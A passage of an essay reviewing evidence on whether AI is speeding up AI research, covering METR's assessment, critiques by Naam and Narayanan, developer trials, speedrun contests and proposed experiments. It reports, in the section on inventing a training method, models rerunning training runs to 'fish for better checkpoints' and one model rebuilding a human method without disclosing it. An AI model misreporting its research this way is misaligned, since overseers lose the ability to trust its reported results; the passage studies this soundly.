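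A jump alone doesn't explain the data that METR published. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with one step at Mythos and no change in the slope, but that the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. On that reading, Anthropic is still accelerating, but the new slope is less than twice the old one.

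### Doubts about the loop itself

In September, before METR's assessment, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made a broader case against an explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and that progress will be very fast by the standards of other technologies. But he calculates from the best current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means the product that has to exceed 1, its current value is 0.1 to 0.2, lower than the 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues found.

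METR's result weakens one of Naam's supporting claims, that there were no signs of acceleration, but it weakens the main claim less. The rough figure of 4 per cent per point implies a loop about a quarter as strong as it needs to be, which is not far from Naam's range. Naam's estimate, like everyone else's, is vulnerable because it depends on returns to research that nobody has measured well. Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

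Naam's November article adds evidence from inside companies. Extrapolation from benchmarks suggests that the best model on 1 September should have had an 80 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimate for OpenAI's actual research tasks is 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. For Google, it is about 9 minutes.

Critics have suggested to Naam that some of the tasks in the data may have been impossible. That would matter a lot at this level of reliability, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect AI system would complete only 80 per cent. Critics have also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam's data comes from those two companies and METR's from Anthropic, so Naam and METR could both be right about the companies they looked at. Naam blames Anthropic for this gap and calls the redactions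 irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, has come to doubt that safety discussions should revolve around this question. Smith published Naam's September essay and wrote in the introduction that AI will probably become strongly superhuman in most respects with or without an explosion. This may well be true, but an explosion would still leave people much less time to prepare.

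### Counting what AI does

Companies also publish more direct measures of automation. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates the trend and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

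The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people are reading far too much into Anthropic's chart. He distinguishes handing a task to AI from automating it, and automating tasks from automating the whole process, making faster progress or setting off an intelligence explosion. His precedent is software development, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear.

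Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because the hardest parts of the job fall between individual tasks, and nobody can specify them well enough to hand them over to AI. AI might also make research more uniform, since everyone uses similar models. The field as a whole could then discover less even if individual researchers produced more.

METR's assessment partly addresses this, because it measured progress and not just delegation. But the tasks were well specified, and Narayanan already expects AI to do well on such tasks.

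OpenAI's figures come from work that its researchers actually gave to AI. In November 2026 it estimated that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate varied by type of task, and was 79 per cent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

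None of these figures measures how much effort people put into supervising AI systems, or whether safety research is speeding up along with capabilities research. Companies could track both by recording how researchers divide their time, how research spending is split between staff and compute, and how often AI systems get around human oversight. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety before Anthropic withdrew that part of the work.

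The share of work that AI leads can also help check claims about uplift. If Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and this part takes no human time, that saving alone makes researchers only about 1.35 times as productive. To reach Cotra's uplift of 10, they would have to do the other 74 per cent more than seven times as fast as they could without AI. Anthropic could test this by timing a sample of that work with and without Claude.

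## Controlled tests of AI improving AI

METR has run randomised trials that time software developers on the same kind of work with and without AI. Other groups have had AI agents do a piece of AI research on their own and compared the results with what people achieved.

### Developers with and without AI

In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 per cent.

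The measured slowdown is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but the evidence that self-reports are unreliable is still relevant. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the developer remembered it taking about 80. Anthropic's researchers make the same kind of guess when they estimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

METR repeated the trial with later tools. Developers from the first study took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though neither result clearly differed from zero. The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and the trial therefore lost the tasks where AI would have helped most. This problem gets worse as AI improves.

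The alternatives to a trial also have faults. *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (Deng, 2026) estimates uplift from 5,305 transcripts of METR staff using Claude Code, but this method gives only an upper bound. Counting finished code is also unreliable, since METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

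All of this concerns ordinary software work. For Good's loop, AI has to improve AI.

### A race to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The hardware never changes, so each record comes from better methods or better code.

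In July 2026, METR used the contest to compare agents with people by cost. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people and the agent would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress on smaller budgets, and people would make more on larger ones. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1 per cent improvement, based on two leading contestants' accounts of how long their records had taken. That cost hardly changed while the training time halved, so ideas were not getting noticeably harder to find over this range.

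METR then gave six models up to five days and $10,000 each, including the cost of chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speed-up that held when rechecked. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, giving them horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's, and described the agents' changes as mostly fiddling with settings.

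The dollar figures depend heavily on what a 1 per cent improvement is assumed to cost people. If it cost $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The agents also spent most of the money on wasteful experiments. Still, a gain of 1.5 per cent for up to $10,000 is not the start of an intelligence explosion.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test in which newer models did much better. It covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents started at 3,290 steps, with eight H200 chips per run and no internet access. The best human result was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in under nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap.

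None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found the same ideas, all similar to published ones, and the good models differed from the rest mainly in how they ran experiments. They repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed earlier, and removed changes that had stopped helping. These are useful research skills, but a self-improvement loop that depends on them could run out of published ideas to recombine.

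### Low apples and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why agents start fast and then slow down. An algorithm is like an apple tree, and each apple is a possible improvement. People can reach all the apples. A robot picks more cheaply but reaches only the low ones. If the robot can reach a share q of the apples, the share left on the tree is:

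q e^(−ax − by) + (1 − q) e^(−ax)

Here x is the money spent on people, y is the money spent on agents, and a and b are the rates at which people and agents, respectively, find apples within reach.

Suppose agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples, and each $1,000 buys a search rate of 1 from agents but only 0.1 from people. The first $1,800 spent on agents picks a third of all the apples. Another $1,800 would pick less than 6 per cent if spent on agents but 11 per cent if spent on people, so spending should switch to people after the first $1,800. If each worked alone, people would overtake agents at about $5,100, which is the expenditure horizon in this example.

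Two agents are therefore not equivalent to two people, unlike in models where AI labour simply adds to the research workforce. Progress jumps when a new AI model makes the improvements within its reach, then returns to its old pace until the next model arrives. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother, because companies release models often and human discoveries bring new improvements within the agents' reach.

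The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a two-day experiment in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a small model's training code. It found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. Karpathy thought the gains were real but not novel. In the NanoGPT contest, a human invention called Muon cut training time by 21 per cent and spread to much larger models, while two of the AI-assisted records gained about 1 per cent each. Cunningham (2026) writes in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all.

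The model's sharp line between reachable and unreachable apples is too simple, though. In METR's test, the newer AI models kept finding gains as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of the budget added a roughly equal gain.

Diminishing returns for each model don't rule out an explosion either. In a second version of the model, the robot eats the apples and grows taller. The loop sustains itself if each centimetre of growth brings enough new apples within reach for the next robot to grow by more than a centimetre. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the present robot's reach, which nobody has counted.

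### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and scaffolds, because testing a change there takes few resources. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests this directly. According to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the system keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and it selects agents by their scores on two programming benchmarks. The agents' language model and some parts of the search stay the same.

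In the original experiment, 80 rounds of rewriting raised the score on SWE-bench from 20 to 50 per cent and on Polyglot from 14 to 31 per cent. These are large gains from changes to the scaffold alone. The experiment ended after 80 rounds, so it doesn't show whether more rounds would have raised the scores further.

Prime Intellect's long runs give a better view of the levelling off. The agents there also built their own research tools as they went, around a model that never changed. The table divides each model's best run into its first 24 hours and the time from then until its last record:

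| Model | Steps cut in the first 24 hours | Steps cut per day afterwards | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 280 | 37 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 245 | 66 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 75 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 23 | 6.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 110 | 81 | 3.0 |

All five models slowed after the first day, and the two longest runs slowed to less than a fifth of their starting pace, but no model had clearly stopped.

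Changing the scaffold made little difference. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps in Prime Intellect's own scaffold and 2,974 in another. That 44-step gap is smaller than the typical gap of 54 steps after a day between two runs of the same model in the same scaffold. In this contest at least, a better model helped far more than a better scaffold, and a loop that only rewrites scaffolds would probably bring smaller and smaller gains.

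### Inventing a method

An agent in the NanoGPT contest gets its score within minutes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task that Epoch AI set in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had to invent a new way of training a model after pretraining, with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

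Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15 per cent, and Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also exaggerated. When progress stalled, they reran nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that did best by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check everything an AI researcher like this produced, which would remove much of the benefit of automating the work.

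GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out during the study, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the highest score of the AI models by partly rebuilding the human method without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up. Neither matched the original, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded, and most human attempts at a new training method fail. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched that method either. The test is good evidence that these models could not produce a strong result on demand, but it doesn't show that they were worse than an average researcher.

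### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues removed the score. They took the research questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of AI use and credits for chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One paper got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the human authors. But they tested the ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course again, and finished with more than half of the AI budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats.

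The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways, so the agent software probably did not cause the failures. The weakness fits what Kinniment and colleagues found on tasks that need judgement.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It tests "experimental taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model chooses experiments for eight research problems, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the experimental compute has twice the expert's taste. The best model, Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the best human attempt (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

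TasteVal supplies the problem and a score to aim for, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models in either of the failed tests. AI may already be better than experts at choosing the next experiment but still poor at recognizing when a question needs a different approach.

TasteVal's trend also depends on the scale used. The best models' taste, measured by compute saved, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. There is no speed-up when taste is measured by final scores on the same tasks, probably because scores rise slowly with extra compute, so a small improvement in score corresponds to a large saving in compute.

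### Randomising labour and compute

These tests measure how good AI is at research, but a self-sustaining loop also depends on how much additional AI labour would achieve with the same chips. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed in 2025 that AI companies measure this by randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get.

The design needs a group that gets more of both. Suppose some teams get ten times the usual labour, some ten times the compute and some ten times both. If labour and compute have equal weight in the CES formula and λ is 0.6, research speeds up by these factors:

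| Extra resources | Labour and compute are substitutes (σ = 2) | Labour and compute are complements (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the labour | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Ten times the compute | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Ten times both | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If a company tested only extra labour and saw a factor of 1.4, it couldn't tell whether the teams had run short of chips or duplicated one another's work. The teams with ten times the labour and ten times the chips aren't short of either, so their result reflects only the duplication.

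Companies could run a cheap version now by using AI agents as the extra labour. The apple-picking model is a reason to interpret the result cautiously. Today's agents can't do the whole job, so ten times as many of them may achieve little, even if ten times as many researchers who can do the whole job would achieve a lot.

### Comparing successive models

A company could also test the loop directly by giving successive models the same research task and the same budget. Suppose it trains two models with equal compute, and the newer one's training code is twice as efficient. Each model then gets a week to improve the code that produced it, with the same number of chips for running both itself and its experiments. The older model makes its code 4 per cent more efficient, and the newer one makes its own code 4.5 per cent more efficient.

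Write g₁ and g₂ for the two percentage gains and A₁ and A₂ for the efficiency of the code each model started from. The elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to efficiency is:

1 + ln(g₂/g₁) / ln(A₂/A₁)

With these numbers, the total elasticity is 1 + ln(4.5/4) / ln(2), or 1.17. This exceeds the threshold of 1 set by Cunningham and colleagues, so growth would accelerate. If the newer model made only a 3 per cent gain, the elasticity would be 0.58 and growth would slow down. It would therefore count against a self-sustaining loop if a newer model made a smaller percentage gain than its predecessor over enough repeats to rule out bad luck.

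The published comparisons start every model from the same place. For example, according to Epoch AI, *PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent the same small models, one H100 chip and ten hours to improve them. In Prime Intellect's contest, Opus 4.8 improved efficiency by 3.5 per cent in the first day and Opus 5 by 8.0 per cent, both from 3,290 steps. But Opus 5 didn't have to start from code that Opus 4.8 had already improved. If it had, many of the easiest improvements would already have been made. A fair test of the loop has to start the newer model from code that the older model has improved as far as it can.

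It would also take many runs. In the NanoGPT contest, the difference between gains of 4 and 4.5 per cent is about 15 steps, much less than the typical gap of 54 between two identical runs. A company would need roughly 80 runs of each model just to make the difference twice its standard error. The total is about as many runs as Prime Intellect did for its whole study, and a large AI company could afford that.

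A failure on such a task would be more informative than a success. AI is best at optimisation with quick, checkable results, so a loop that fades there is unlikely to sustain itself in research where results take months and nobody can score them automatically.
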